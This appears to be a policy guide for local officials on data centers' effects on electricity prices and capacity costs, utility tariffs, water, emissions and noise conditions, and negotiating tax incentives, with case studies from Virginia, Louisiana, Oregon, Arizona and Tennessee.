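PJM runs the high-voltage grid for 67 million people in all or parts of 13 states, from New Jersey to Illinois, and the District of Columbia. Companies that supply electricity there must pay for both electricity and capacity, which is a power plant's commitment to be available when demand peaks. PJM forecasts how much capacity the region will need and buys it at auction, paying every winning plant the same price.

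That rule makes a small increase in demand expensive for everyone. Suppose the region needs 100,000 megawatts and the price is $100 per megawatt per day, for a total of $10 million a day. Data centers then add 5,000 megawatts, and the price rises to $150. The data centers pay $750,000 a day for their own capacity, while everyone else's cost rises from $10 million to $15 million.

PJM's annual capacity cost rose from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion in one year, and Brookings attributes about $8 billion, or nearly two thirds, of the increase to data centers. The region's independent market monitor later calculated that data centers accounted for $6.3 billion of the cost of the July 2026 auction and nearly half of the $63.6 billion total for the last four auctions, according to *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (Howland, 2026).

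PJM (2026) announced that the price in the July auction reached the federal limit of $325 per megawatt per day, for a total of $16.4 billion. The limit holds down bills for now, but the auction still left the region 6,831 megawatts short of its reliability standard. High prices are supposed to attract new power plants, but new plants and upgrades added only 525 megawatts, while the forecast of peak demand rose by about 2,000.

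Customers will pay less than the $16.4 billion, because some utilities own their plants or have bought capacity under long contracts. The increase is large for customers without that protection. Utility Dive, a trade publication, quotes an energy company's estimate that an industrial customer using 10 megawatts will pay roughly $70,000 a month for capacity in 2028, up from about $6,000 in 2024.

Because PJM buys capacity years ahead, customers can end up paying to supply data centers that nobody has built. In November 2026 the market monitor and state advocates for household customers asked PJM to postpone its December auction until it removed data centers from the forecast. They warned of billions in unnecessary costs, according to *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction* (Howland, 2026).

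Some analysts blame PJM instead of the data centers. *Full of Cold Air* (Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, rebuilds the model PJM uses to decide how much capacity to buy and estimates that the model's errors cost residents $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. SemiAnalysis sells its own model of the grid, so it has an interest in criticizing PJM's. Both explanations could be true. If PJM overstates what the region needs, supply looks tighter than it is, and each new data center pushes the price up further.

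States have much of the power to settle who pays. In August 2026 PJM asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates wholesale power and interstate transmission, to approve a "backstop" auction for new supply. PJM acknowledged that the plan would succeed only if states protected their retail customers from cost shifts, according to *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall* (Howland, 2026). A month earlier, advocates from five states had complained that a FERC order on large customers in PJM did not settle who pays for transmission upgrades, according to *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs* (Howland, 2026).

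### Virginia's bills now and in 2040

For its 2024 report, JLARC hired the energy consultancy E3 to check whether data centers in Virginia were paying for what they used. E3 independently calculated how much each class of customer should pay and compared the results with the rates of Dominion Energy, the state's largest utility, and two electric cooperatives. E3 calculated that households should pay 40 percent of Dominion's generation costs and 53 percent of its transmission costs, and Dominion assigned them 41 and 55 percent. Dominion assigned 16 percent of transmission costs to the class that includes most data centers, compared with E3's 18 percent. JLARC concluded that data centers were paying their full cost of service, though the small differences all favored them.

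E3 then modeled the effects of growing demand. The table shows how much JLARC finds data centers would add to the monthly bill of a household using 1,000 kilowatt-hours, in 2024 dollars. Such a household paid about $90 a month for generation and transmission in 2023.

| Growth in demand | 2030 | 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained, meeting the state's clean energy law | $23 | $37 |
| Unconstrained, ignoring the law | $22 | $33 |
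| Half of that growth, meeting the law | $7 | $14 |
| Half of that growth, ignoring the law | $6 | $14 |

JLARC doubts that Virginia could build fast enough to supply unconstrained growth, so $14 is the more plausible figure. Even the slower growth behind that figure would require 80 to 90 percent more generating capacity by 2040. The estimate leaves out local distribution costs and many smaller transmission projects.

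Households can pay more even when data centers pay their full share, because the total cost grows. Virginia's rates divide the cost of new plants among all customers according to their use, so a household pays for part of a plant that the utility would not have built without the data centers. Rates also lag behind demand, because Dominion reallocates generation costs only every two years and demand can shift a good deal in between.

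At $14 a month, 50,000 households would pay $8.4 million a year. That cost comes from the whole industry's growth and can't be attributed to one project, but it makes a county's tax revenue an incomplete measure of the benefit. A single state also can't fully protect its residents. JLARC points out that if Virginia slowed construction, companies could build elsewhere in PJM and still raise energy prices across the region.

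### What happened to retail prices

Between 2015 and 2024, states with more data center growth did not generally have larger increases in electricity prices. Marginal Revolution's *Are new data centers boosting electricity prices?* (2025) quotes a press report on research by the consultancy Brattle. Demand in North Dakota rose almost 40 percent, partly because of data centers, and prices fell by about 3 cents per kilowatt-hour after inflation. In California, demand fell slightly and prices rose by more than 6 cents. But California's utilities spent heavily on wildfire prevention, and companies may choose states where they expect cheap power, so the comparison does not show how data centers affected prices.

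In *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026) tried to remove that problem with an instrumental variable, something that affects where data centers go but has no other connection to electricity prices. They used the length of interstate highway that the federal government planned in each state in 1947, because fiber-optic cables often follow those highways and data centers follow the fiber. After adjusting for population and economic output, they attributed any remaining link between planned highways and today's prices to data centers.

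They estimate that a doubling of data center capacity lowered the average residential price by 3.5 percent, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 12.1 percent. For 2019 to 2024 alone, the estimate was 1.7 percent. They attribute this to fixed costs being spread over more electricity sales. Two of the three researchers work at the Electric Power Research Institute, which is funded by utilities, and utilities profit from selling more power.

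It is reasonable to conclude that data centers did not raise the average household price before 2025, but the estimate that they cut it by 3.5 percent is less certain. In the full sample, the link between the highways and data center growth was too weak to meet the usual statistical standard, although it was stronger for 2019 to 2024. Because a state's 1947 highway plan never changes, Watten and colleagues also had to compare each state with neighbors in the same region instead of with its own past. When they compared each state with its own past, without using the highways, the estimated effect was a tenth as large.

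*Is AI Trained on Public Money?* (Garcia-Appendini, Mihet and Feher, 2025) also found no detectable local effect on prices from 2010 to 2023, though its model suggests that larger increases in demand could affect them.

The county-level studies behind the job estimates point the other way. Yue and Zeng found that retail electricity prices rose by about 5 percent after a data center began operating, though they say this effect is harder to establish than their other results. They could measure it only where a utility's territory was small enough to match the county, and most utilities serve many counties. A small utility has fewer customers to share the cost of a new substation or power contract, so the result may not apply to a county served by a company the size of Dominion.

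In their May 2026 version, Alvarez and colleagues reported that each 2.7-fold increase in a county's data center revenue raised electricity prices by 0.9 percent between 1995 and 2020. That figure may not be a percentage. They list the average price increase over those 25 years as 3.8 percent, but the national average price rose by about half. The formula they used works like a percentage for large numbers and leaves very small ones almost unchanged. If they entered prices in dollars per kilowatt-hour, the 3.8 percent is 3.8 cents, and the effect of data centers is 0.9 cents, roughly 8 percent of the 2020 price. On either reading, the effect disappeared when they compared counties only with others in the same state. That could mean that data centers had no effect, or that customers across a whole state share the cost, which a comparison between its counties cannot detect. In the latest version,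 which measures a county's suitability for data centers differently, they again find higher prices, but only later in the period.

### Wholesale prices

Kay, Reaser and Taylor (2026), in *Processing Power*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, estimated the effect of data centers on wholesale electricity prices without using retail prices. They modeled nearly every fossil-fuel power plant in the country and, for each hour from 2021 to 2025, calculated which plants would run with data centers and without them. Their estimate is the difference between the two cases in the cost of the last plant needed.

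Data centers raised wholesale electricity prices by 2 to 6 percent on average. In the area covering Virginia and the Carolinas, the increase was more than 10 percent, or about $5 per megawatt-hour. In Texas, which has the second-largest concentration of data centers, it was less than $1, probably because companies there built new power plants quickly. Kay and colleagues estimate that between 2021 and 2025 wholesale buyers paid about $12.6 billion more than the extra electricity cost to produce. Power plant owners keep that money in competitive markets, but in regulated markets it should eventually return to customers.

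By 2028, data centers could raise wholesale electricity prices by 50 percent if companies build everything they have proposed and run every site at full power, or by about 20 percent if they build only part of it and use it less heavily. Kay and colleagues consider the 50 percent case highly unlikely. Energy makes up about half of a retail bill, so a 20 percent rise in wholesale prices would add about 10 percent. The model behind these estimates holds the supply of power plants fixed and leaves out what customers pay for power lines, so it can't show whether the whole bill goes up or down.

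### Why the results can all hold

| Source | Place and period | Price measured | Effect of data centers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watten and colleagues | 48 states, 2015–2024 | Average residential price | Down 3.5% per doubling of capacity |
| Garcia-Appendini and colleagues | United States, 2010–2023 | Local retail price | None detected |
| Yue and Zeng | Counties with small utility territories | Local retail price | Up about 5% |
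| Alvarez and colleagues, May version | Counties, 1995–2020 | Average retail price | Small rise; none within states |
| Kay and colleagues | United States, 2021–2025 | Wholesale electricity | Up 2% to 6% |
| Howland, citing the market monitor | PJM, last four auctions | Capacity | Nearly half of $63.6 billion |
| JLARC | Dominion households, forecast to 2040 | Generation and transmission | Up $14 to $37 a month |

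Wholesale and retail prices can move in opposite directions. Suppose a household pays 16 cents per kilowatt-hour, half for energy and half for fixed costs. If data centers raise energy costs by 4 percent, the energy portion rises by 0.32 cents. If they also increase sales by 5 percent while total fixed costs stay the same, the fixed portion falls by 0.38 cents, and the household pays slightly less. But if energy costs rise 20 percent and the utility has to expand its plants and lines as fast as its sales grow, the fixed portion stays at 8 cents, the energy portion rises by 1.6 cents, and the bill goes up 10 percent.

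The retail data that Watten and colleagues used end in 2024, before customers in PJM began paying the $14.7 billion capacity price in June 2025. Much of the growth they studied took place on a grid with spare capacity. They warn that gas turbines and transformers are now scarce, and that their result could reverse if new supply costs more than existing supply. An official who reads that data centers lower bills should ask whether the local utility still has spare capacity, because the claim depends on it.

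### The terms of a large-load tariff

A utility can protect its other customers with a large-load tariff, a set of regulator-approved terms for very big customers. The tariff applies to every such customer, so the protection does not depend on how well one council negotiates.

AEP Ohio, the utility that serves Columbus, proposed one of the best-known electricity rate plans for data centers in 2024, and Ohio's utility commission approved a version in July 2025. It covers new data centers larger than 25 megawatts. For up to 12 years, including a four-year build-up period, each must pay for at least 85 percent of the power capacity it reserves, even if it uses less. The data center company must also show it can afford these payments, and it owes an exit fee if it cancels the project.

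Suppose a company reserves 500 megawatts and uses 300, and the charge for the power lines is $10,000 per megawatt per month, a round number for illustration.

1. Without a minimum, the company pays for the 300 megawatts it uses, or $3 million a month.
2. The minimum is 85 percent of 500, or 425 megawatts, so under the tariff it pays $4.25 million.
3. The utility built for 500 megawatts, which should bring in $5 million. The shortfall is $750,000 a month, compared with $2 million without the tariff.
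4. A company that had reserved only 300 megawatts would pay $3 million. Reserving too much costs this one $1.25 million a month, or $15 million a year.

The last figure may matter most, because companies often ask for power in several places at once, and a utility that plans for every request will build too much. AEP Ohio reported that data center requests fell from about 30,000 megawatts to 13,000 after the tariff took effect.

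The Ohio tariff does not cover every cost. AEP Ohio delivers power but does not own power plants, so the minimum bill pays for lines and does not address capacity prices in PJM. If the utility recovers the cost of a line over 30 years, a 12-year contract also ends with most of that period remaining. Another customer may take over the line, but none has committed to doing so.

In November 2025 Virginia's regulators approved a Dominion tariff that covers power plants as well as lines. From 2027, customers of 25 megawatts or more must sign 14-year contracts and pay for at least 85 percent of the line capacity they reserve and 60 percent of the generation. The company above reserves 500 megawatts and uses 300, so its generation minimum would equal its actual use. It would pay nothing for the other 200 megawatts of generation that Dominion had planned for it. A council should therefore ask for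 the line and generation minimums separately.

Utilities can protect themselves against unpaid bills by requiring collateral, which is money or a guarantee that a company puts up in advance. One Virginia cooperative told JLARC that it expected data centers to use 4,000 megawatts, with a weekly energy bill of $20 million to $40 million. A billing dispute can take 30 to 60 days. At $30 million a week, the cooperative could be owed $130 million to $260 million before it was able to cut off service, and its other members would have to cover whatever the data centers didn't pay. Some cooperatives therefore bill weekly and require deposits, but others said that data center companies resist posting enough collateral to cover a price spike.

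An exit fee also matters where large customers can switch suppliers. Virginia lets many of them buy power from other suppliers, which leaves the remaining customers to pay for the utility's plants. Dominion estimated that if every eligible customer left, the others would pay over $600 million more a year, or about $150 for a typical household.

### Meta's data center in Louisiana

Meta's site in Richland Parish, a poor farming area in northeastern Louisiana, combines a power contract with a tax break. Meta announced the $10 billion project in December 2024 and promised at least 500 permanent jobs. In August 2025 Louisiana's Public Service Commission voted 4 to 1 to let the utility Entergy build three gas-fired power plants for the site. Together they would cost about $3.2 billion and have a capacity of about 2,260 megawatts. Entergy expected to finish them in 2028 and 2029.

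Meta's contract with Entergy lasts 15 years, but gas plants of this kind run for 30 years or more. Entergy argues that Meta's payments will cover the plants' costs during the contract, and that other customers will gain from newer, more efficient plants and from Meta's contribution to shared costs. Consumer and environmental groups replied that Meta could leave halfway through the plants' lives.

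If Entergy recovers the $3.2 billion evenly over 30 years, $1.6 billion will be left to recover when the contract ends. That averages about $1,450 for each of Entergy Louisiana's roughly 1.1 million customers before financing costs, although industrial customers would pay much of it. The loss would be smaller if Meta renewed, if another large customer arrived, or if Entergy needed the plants to replace old ones. None of these is certain, and the contract does not oblige Meta to renew. Opponents also objected that all of Entergy's customers would help pay for a transmission line costing about $550 million.

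Louisiana passed a sales tax exemption for data centers in 2024. If equipment makes up 77.5 percent of the $10 billion, as it does on Walczak's model site, the state's 5 percent tax on the first set of equipment would have been about $388 million, or $775,000 for each promised job. That excludes local sales tax, tax on replacement servers and the parish's property tax break. Adding the $1.6 billion would raise the figure to almost $4 million per job. Counting all of it as a cost would be wrong because customers may never have to pay it, but leaving it out would assume there is no risk that they will.

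Meta has been building since the announcement and planned to continue through 2030. In October 2025 it sold 80 percent of the project to funds managed by Blue Owl Capital, an investment firm, in a deal that valued the development at about $27 billion. Meta now leases the buildings for an initial four years, with options to extend, and has guaranteed investors part of the site's value for the first 16 years of operation. The guarantee protects lenders against an early departure by Meta for slightly longer than the electricity contract lasts. When the owner, the tenant and the utility's customer are different entities, regulators elsewhere should check which company owes the minimum power payments and whether the parent company guarantees them.

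### What the companies have pledged

In January 2026 Microsoft promised to ask utilities to charge it enough to cover the cost of serving its data centers, and said it would not seek local property tax cuts. In March the White House issued a proclamation called the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, which Watten and colleagues link to public anger about electricity bills. The seven signers, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, agreed to pay for the new power plants and grid upgrades that their data centers require, whether or not they use the power.

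The pledge is voluntary. It sets no penalty and gives households no right to a refund if their bills go up. Many developers and colocation companies did not sign it, including some that build sites the signers rent.

A more basic problem is that "full cost" can mean the wires to the site, upgrades further along the network, a share of new power plants, or the rise in market prices that other customers pay. Virginia's data centers were already paying their full cost of service when JLARC projected that households would pay $14 to $37 more. A company could fully keep a pledge to pay its full cost of service, and household bills would still rise. Paying for new supply does more because it also limits the rise in market prices, provided the plants would not otherwise have been built and they open by the time the data center needs them.

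Kay and colleagues are uncertain whether such commitments will stop costs from reaching other customers once regulators translate them into rates. State utility commissions are best placed to check, because they can require that a company's promise appear in a tariff or contract, see the utility's accounts, and order a study of what each class of customer pays. Kansas, Michigan and Delaware have pursued minimum bills or long contracts for large new customers, according to Watten and colleagues. In PJM, companies can also sign contracts of ten years or more directly with the owners of new power plants, and PJM has been helping to arrange these contracts since June 2026. A signed contract for a specific plant is far easier to verify than a general promise to pay.

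City and county officials have less power over rates, unless the city owns the utility. They can still ask for the evidence before they vote on a tax break:

- Which tariff will the site be on, and has the state commission approved it?
- How many megawatts has the company reserved, and what is the minimum bill if it uses 60 percent of that?
- How many years will the utility take to recover the cost of the plants and lines, and how many years does the contract last?
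- Who pays if the company cancels before the site opens?

If the company cites its national pledge instead of answering, officials can ask it to put the same promise in the power contract.

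## Turning water, air and noise promises into conditions

Companies also make promises about a data center's water use, emissions and noise. State commissions set electricity rates, but local officials at the water utility, the zoning board or the county health department handle most of these promises. Press statements aren't binding, so those officials need to know which figures to ask for and where to put them in writing.

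### Why water use varies so much

A data center withdraws between 270 gallons and 3.9 million gallons of water a day, according to the Pacific Institute (2026), a water research group. Most of the difference comes from how the building gets rid of its heat. An evaporative system removes heat by evaporating water in a cooling tower. A dry system blows outside air over coils, like a car radiator, and uses almost no water.

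The phrase "closed-loop" can hide this difference because it often describes only the pipes that carry heat away from the servers, which reuse the same liquid. The building still has to release that heat outdoors. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a campus in Indiana with closed-loop liquid cooling whose owner has still secured 8 million gallons of water a day, mainly for evaporative cooling in hot weather. A council should ask how the building will release its heat on the hottest day of the year.

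A data center with water-cooled chillers uses about 1.9 liters of water on site for each kilowatt-hour of electricity, and one with air-cooled chillers uses about 0.03 liters, according to figures compiled by Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid. At those rates, a site drawing 100 megawatts all year would use about 440 million gallons with water-cooled chillers and 7 million with air-cooled chillers.

Dry cooling needs more electricity. Large technology companies say evaporative cooling cuts a site's demand by 25 to 35 percent, especially in summer, though they cite this figure when asking towns for water. The gap is smaller over a whole year. Han and colleagues report that one company's mostly dry data center in Nevada used 6 to 10 percent more energy for the same computing than its evaporative one. If the 100-megawatt site used 10 percent more electricity, and gas plants supplied the extra, those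 plants would consume about 27 million more gallons of water a year. Dry cooling would still save more than 400 million gallons overall. Its main drawback is the extra demand on the grid on hot afternoons, when power is scarcest.

JLARC obtained 2023 figures from water utilities for most of Virginia's data centers. Most buildings used no more than 6.7 million gallons, the yearly use of an average large office building, and some used less than a typical household. But 11 buildings used more than 50 million gallons each, and one used 243 million. Those 11 accounted for at least a third of the industry's 2.1 billion gallons. JLARC counted each building separately, so a council considering a six-building campus would need to add up the use of all six.

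National totals for data center water use are low, but they are a poor guide to the effect on one town. *The Data Center Water Problem Is Soluble* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, puts data centers' water consumption at less than 1 percent of the American total, including the water used by the power plants that supply them. Those power plants account for most of the consumption, about three quarters in a Harvard study of 472 large data centers described in the Salata Institute's *Study maps water footprint of AI data centers* (2026). The water they use is usually not drinking water and may come from another county, while a data center's cooling water generally comes through the town's own pipes.

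In the latest version of their county study, Alvarez and colleagues find that data centers led to sustained increases in water withdrawn for public supply. Some of the increase may come from new residents and businesses rather than cooling, but the local utility has to supply the water either way.

### The hottest day

Engineers size pipes, pumps and treatment plants for the day of highest demand, using the peaking factor, which is a customer's water use on its highest day divided by its average daily use. Han and colleagues estimate that data centers have factors of 3 to 10, compared with 1.5 to 2.5 for a utility's other customers combined. The factor is highest at dry-cooled sites that add water only in hot weather, because they use so little the rest of the year.

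One planned AI data center in Wisconsin has requested 700,000 gallons of water a day but expects to average about 23,000, because it needs cooling water for at most 480 hours a year. It would use about 8.4 million gallons a year, slightly more than JLARC's large office building. On its peak day, it could use as much water as 38 such buildings use on an average day. The company could truthfully compare the site's annual use to an office building's, but the town would still have to be able to supply 700,000 gallons in a day.

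That capacity is expensive. Han and colleagues collected the costs in the table, and some of those costs include sewer works. The last column shows the cost divided by the capacity.

| Project | Peak water per day | Cost of works | Cost per gallon of daily capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leesburg, Virginia | 640,000 gallons | $25 million | $39 |
| Larger planned site in Virginia | 8 million gallons | About $300 million | $38 |
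| Small town in Wisconsin | 1.2 million gallons | More than $100 million | More than $83 |
| Site needing a new pump station | 100,000 gallons | $5.4 million | $54 |

In all four cases the company paid or expects to pay. When companies don't pay, the cost can fall on residents. In Newton County, Georgia, forecasters expect upgrades for industrial demand and other growth to raise water rates by 33 percent over two years, unless the county finds outside money. Rates there normally rise about 2 percent a year.

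Finding and developing a new water source can take 20 years, so a town can't always buy more water when it needs it. Officials in one Virginia county acknowledged that raising a data center's supply from 2 million to 8 million gallons a day would limit the water available to neighboring localities and hurt their economic development. A council that gives its spare water capacity to one company may also have none left for later employers.

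### The Dalles, Oregon

Google opened its first data center in The Dalles, Oregon, a city of about 16,000 people, in 2006. Google's share of the city's water rose from 12 percent in 2012 to about a third in 2024, when it used 434 million gallons. By contrast, the City of Hillsboro (2026), also in Oregon, reports that data centers used 1.76 percent of its water in 2025.

When Google proposed two more buildings in 2021, it called its water use a trade secret. Council members learned the expected figure only shortly before they voted, according to *Big tech data centers spark worry over scarce Western water* (2021). They approved the deal unanimously while the public still did not know how much water Google used, as Selsky, in *City OKs Google data centers amid secrecy, water worries*, reported. "'Trust me' is not a great response," one council member said in Fortune's *Is Google a bad neighbor?*

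The Oregonian requested records of Google's water use, and the city of The Dalles sued to keep them secret. Google contributed more than $100,000 to the lawsuit, according to *We Now Know How Much Water Google’s Oregon Data Centers Use* (Moss, 2022). The city settled after 13 months. It released ten years of data and agreed to honor future requests, according to *Google’s Water Use Soaring in the Dalles, Records Show*, WaterWatch's reprint of the newspaper's report. The agreement has worked so far. In December 2025 the city gave Oregon Public Broadcasting the figures for later years, which appear in *The Dalles’ mayor called OPB’s data center story inaccurate* (Ehrlich, 2026).

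Google also agreed to provide $28.5 million of wells, storage tanks and pump stations, and transferred some groundwater rights to the city. In return, the city guaranteed Google a certain amount of water each year. Google signed its property tax agreement the day after the council approved the water deal, and the mayor described the two as closely related. A guaranteed supply protects the company in a drought, but residents need a limit on how much water it can take.

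The payment did not settle who would pay for later expansion. *As Google’s water demands grow, The Dalles aims to pull more* (Ehrlich, 2026) reports that the city's plans would cost about $260 million over 20 years, including $70 million for a larger reservoir. Taxes and other revenue from Google should cover almost a quarter. Loans and higher water rates would cover the rest, and the city forecasts that residential rates will rise 99 percent by 2036. Google and the city deny that the reservoir is for Google, and the city has wanted a larger one since 1991. But the city's population grew 12 percent between 2012 and 2024, while Google's water use grew 316 percent.

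By January 2026 the House had passed a bill to give the city the national forest land around the reservoir, and the bill was before a Senate committee. In November the city launched a web page answering questions about data centers (Avery, *The Dalles launches data center FAQ page*). Google pays seven times as much tax as the county's next-largest taxpayer because the tax break on its first data center has expired.

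### Tucson, Arizona

Project Blue was a plan for a large data center on county land outside Tucson. The developer, Beale Infrastructure, wanted the city to annex the site so the city's water utility could serve it. Beale offered to pay for a pipeline carrying reclaimed wastewater and promised to replace more water than the site consumed. Many residents doubted the promise and objected to the secrecy around the project. In August 2025 the city council voted unanimously against annexation.

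Beale then pursued the project outside the city with an air-cooled design that needs little water. In December 2025 state regulators approved its power agreement with Tucson Electric Power. The council's refusal led to a design that uses less water, but it also cost the council the chance to control the project through a water contract. Air cooling also takes more electricity than water cooling, and that electricity comes from the utility that serves Tucson's households.

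Two Arizona communities have rejected data centers because of worries about water, according to E&E News' *Thirsty data centers fuel local angst over water infrastructure*.

### Memphis, Tennessee

Elon Musk's company xAI opened a data center in southwest Memphis in 2024. It promised to build a roughly $80 million plant that would recycle city wastewater for cooling and spare the aquifer that supplies the city's drinking water. The plant saves no drinking water until it runs, so the promise needs a completion date and a limit on drinking water use until then.

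The company also needed more electricity than the grid could supply at first, so it ran gas turbines without an air permit, relying on an exemption for temporary equipment. The Southern Environmental Law Center, acting for the NAACP, argued that the exemption did not apply and counted as many as 35 turbines. In July 2025 the county health department issued a permit for 15 of them, and opponents appealed. xAI has since used turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, to power a second site.

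By the time the health department ruled, the turbines had been running for about a year. Virginia requires data centers to get permits for backup generators before running them. JLARC counted about 8,000 diesel generators with permits, nearly all of which may run only in emergencies or for maintenance. Each site's permit also caps its yearly emissions, and in 2023 the industry emitted 7 percent of what its permits allowed. The caps would still allow heavy pollution during a long blackout. If every site in Northern Virginia reached its limit, together they would emit over 9,000 tons of nitrogen oxides, about half of what the region normally emits in a year.

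### Noise rules that miss the noise

Cooling equipment makes a constant low hum. JLARC found that residents had complained about noise from at least 15 sites in Virginia, about 10 percent of the total, and some reported migraines and lost sleep. Measurements near such sites ranged from 40 to 59 decibels. Loudoun, Prince William and Fairfax counties generally allow 55 or 60 in residential areas, so most of the noise was legal.

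Localities wrote their noise rules for parties and barking dogs. Most of the rules use A-weighted decibels, which give little weight to low frequencies. They may also ignore how long a sound lasts. Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid cite a federal guideline of 55 decibels for avoiding annoyance outdoors. This is a day-night average, which adds 10 decibels to any sound at night. A constant 55-decibel hum averages about 61 on that measure and would have to drop to about 49 to meet the guideline.

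Virginia law limits the civil penalty for a repeated noise violation to $500. Walczak's $1 billion model site earns that in a little over a minute. Residents of one Prince William neighborhood complained about noise in May 2022, and the owner had not fully fixed it by October 2024.

JLARC recommended that the state let localities set noise limits in their zoning rules, using a measure such as C-weighted decibels that captures low frequencies, and enforce them with stronger penalties. It also recommended letting localities require a sound study before approving a project, because companies told JLARC that quieting a finished building is difficult and expensive.

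### Terms that hold

The cases suggest five ways to make a promise enforceable:

1. Put a metered cap in the water contract, for the highest day as well as the year. An annual limit alone would not stop the Wisconsin site from taking 700,000 gallons on a hot day. Rogers, Ota and colleagues (2026), in *The Infrastructure Equation*, who drew on a workshop of experts in Georgia, also suggest lower limits during droughts and prices that rise with use.
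2. Make the company pay for pipes, pumps and treatment before the utility orders them. Otherwise other customers bear the cost if the company cancels. The agreement should also cover sewer capacity, since some cooling water returns as wastewater.
3. Have the utility publish each site's monthly use and highest day from its own meters. The contract should state that these figures are not trade secrets. Reporting is still poor in many places. Buckley (2026), in *Oregon data centers by the numbers*, describes major gaps in the water data for the state's 111 data centers.
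4. Write the promise into a permit or zoning approval that the company needs before it can operate. Some Virginia officials were unsure whether they could require water estimates, and in some approvals the planners and the water utility did not share that information. Where the law is unclear, a council can ask the developer to accept the condition as part of a rezoning.
5. Set penalties above what the company would save by breaking the rule. Suppose that staying under a daily water cap costs $50,000 in extra electricity. With a fine of $10,000, the company gains $40,000 by exceeding the cap. The fine has to be more than $50,000, or more than $100,000 if inspectors catch only half of the violations. A meter catches them all, so it makes a smaller fine sufficient.

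Losing the tax break can be the penalty for breaking these promises. JLARC suggested that Virginia could make its sales tax exemption conditional on cleaner generators in Northern Virginia and sound studies for new sites near homes. At Walczak's model site the exemption is worth about $9.7 million a year, so losing it would matter far more than a $500 fine. The state could also suspend the exemption or require repayment.

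A state condition would also apply inside and outside city limits, unlike a Tucson water contract. It would not cover a company that moves its turbines to another state, as xAI did.

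## Keeping bargaining power in the negotiation

A company will accept a water cap or a smaller tax break only if it wants the site enough. A local government's bargaining power therefore depends on what the company would do if officials refused the company's terms, and the company knows that far better than they do.

### What the winner of a bidding contest pays

Suppose Ash County and Birch County both want a data center. Ash values it at $60 million, counting future tax revenue and jobs, less the cost of public services. Birch values it at $40 million. Neither county should offer a subsidy larger than its own valuation.

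If the two sites suit the company equally well and both counties can see the offers, Birch drops out at $40 million. Ash wins by offering slightly more and keeps about $20 million of the value. The winning offer changes if the company prefers one site, for example because power is cheaper there.

| What the company prefers | Ash's smallest winning offer | Value Ash keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Neither site | $40 million | $20 million |
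| Ash's site, by $15 million | $25 million | $35 million |
| Birch's site, by $10 million | $50 million | $10 million |
| Ash's site, and it has already committed to build there | Nothing | $60 million |

Now suppose that Ash can't see Birch's offer, and the company hints that it is $55 million. Ash matches it and keeps only $5 million. It has overpaid by $15 million if the company has no preference, by $30 million if the company prefers Ash's site by $15 million, and by the full $55 million if the company had already committed. If the company has no preference and Ash instead guesses that $35 million will be enough, it loses the project to Birch's $40 million offer, even though it would have paid up to $60 million.

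Ash can lose money even when nothing in the negotiation is hidden from it, if it has overestimated the project's value. If the data center is worth $35 million to the county, winning it for $40 million leaves residents $5 million worse off.

### Subsidy contests as auctions

In *Bidding for Firms*, Slattery (2025) models the competition between states as an open auction of this kind. The data cover about 400 large subsidy deals from 2002 to 2017, according to the Microeconomic Insights summary of the same title. The average firm promised 1,400 jobs and received $150 million over ten years. In the model, as in the table, the winning subsidy makes up for what the company loses by not choosing the runner-up, so a state with a disadvantage has to pay more. For example, a state that raises its corporate tax rate by one percentage point has to offer an average-sized manufacturer about $11 million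 more.

Slattery estimates that about half of these firms would have chosen other locations if no state had offered subsidies. That is well above Bartik's estimate of 2 to 25 percent for typical incentives, probably because Slattery studied large deals that several states competed for. Competition sent some firms to places that valued them more, but the total gain to firms and states was under 5 percent, and the firms kept all of it. The states spent more than $40 billion, but the value they got from the firms rose by only about $13 billion.

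The model fits negotiated grants and abatements better than a data center's sales tax exemption, which most states give to any site that meets the conditions. It also assumes that states learn about each other's offers as the company negotiates with each of them. *Government Incentives and Firm Location Choices* (Kim, 2020) instead models a first-price auction, in which bidders submit sealed offers and the winner pays its own bid. When offers are secret, a real negotiation is closer to Kim's model, except that the company sees every bid and can choose what to tell each bidder.

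South Carolina raised its offer to BMW from $35 million to $150 million after the company received a competing bid from Nebraska, according to *Exit Options in Firm-Government Negotiations* (Jensen 2017). Internal company documents later showed that Nebraska had not been a contender.

### Companies that had already chosen

Jensen studied Chapter 313, a Texas program that cut school property taxes for large industrial projects and closed to new applicants in 2022. State law fixed the size of the tax break, and the state replaced most of the revenue the school district lost. The district and the company negotiated only how much of the tax break the company would return to the district in cash. The company's one real threat was to build elsewhere, so a company that could leave should have returned little.

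In 257 projects, companies gave back an average of 31 percent of the tax break. A consultant who had negotiated more than half of the early agreements told a newspaper in 2007 that only four companies had needed the incentive. Those four, which were building a Toyota truck plant, a refinery expansion and two chip plants, gave back between 0 and 7 percent. Jensen uses the payments and the opinions of five experts to estimate that only 15 percent of the companies would have invested in another state without the program.

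That share isn't a good guide to data centers. Nearly half of the projects were wind farms, which need windy sites, and the experts had opinions on fewer than half of the projects. The pattern of payments is more useful. The chemical company BASF gave back 2 percent for its first project in one district and 27 percent for an expansion seven years later. Sweetwater Power gave back 5 percent for its first wind farm, then 44 and 62 percent when it expanded into neighboring districts.

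Data center campuses also grow in phases, so a county can usually ask for more once the first buildings are up. It gives up that advantage if it promises at the outset to give every later phase the same abatement.

### Nondisclosure agreements

Officials often give up their best source of information, other local governments, by signing a nondisclosure agreement at the start. A typical agreement bars one county from asking another what it has offered. Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* (2026) reports that two researchers found such agreements in at least 25 of the 31 Virginia data center projects they surveyed.

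In late 2025, a resident of Shreveport, Louisiana, asked the mayor and several legislators whether a data center was coming. None would answer because all of them had signed nondisclosure agreements. In February 2026 the governor announced a $12 billion Amazon project there, as Type Investigations (2026) reported. Some Louisiana legislators have signed general agreements that cover all of the state development agency's projects, and many of them sit on committees that discuss bills that could benefit those projects. For its site in Richland Parish, Meta required everyone in the negotiations to sign an agreement drafted by its own lawyers, which obliged the state to seek court protection against public records requests, according to 10/12 Industry Report's *NDAs have become central to the pursuit of Louisiana megaprojects*.

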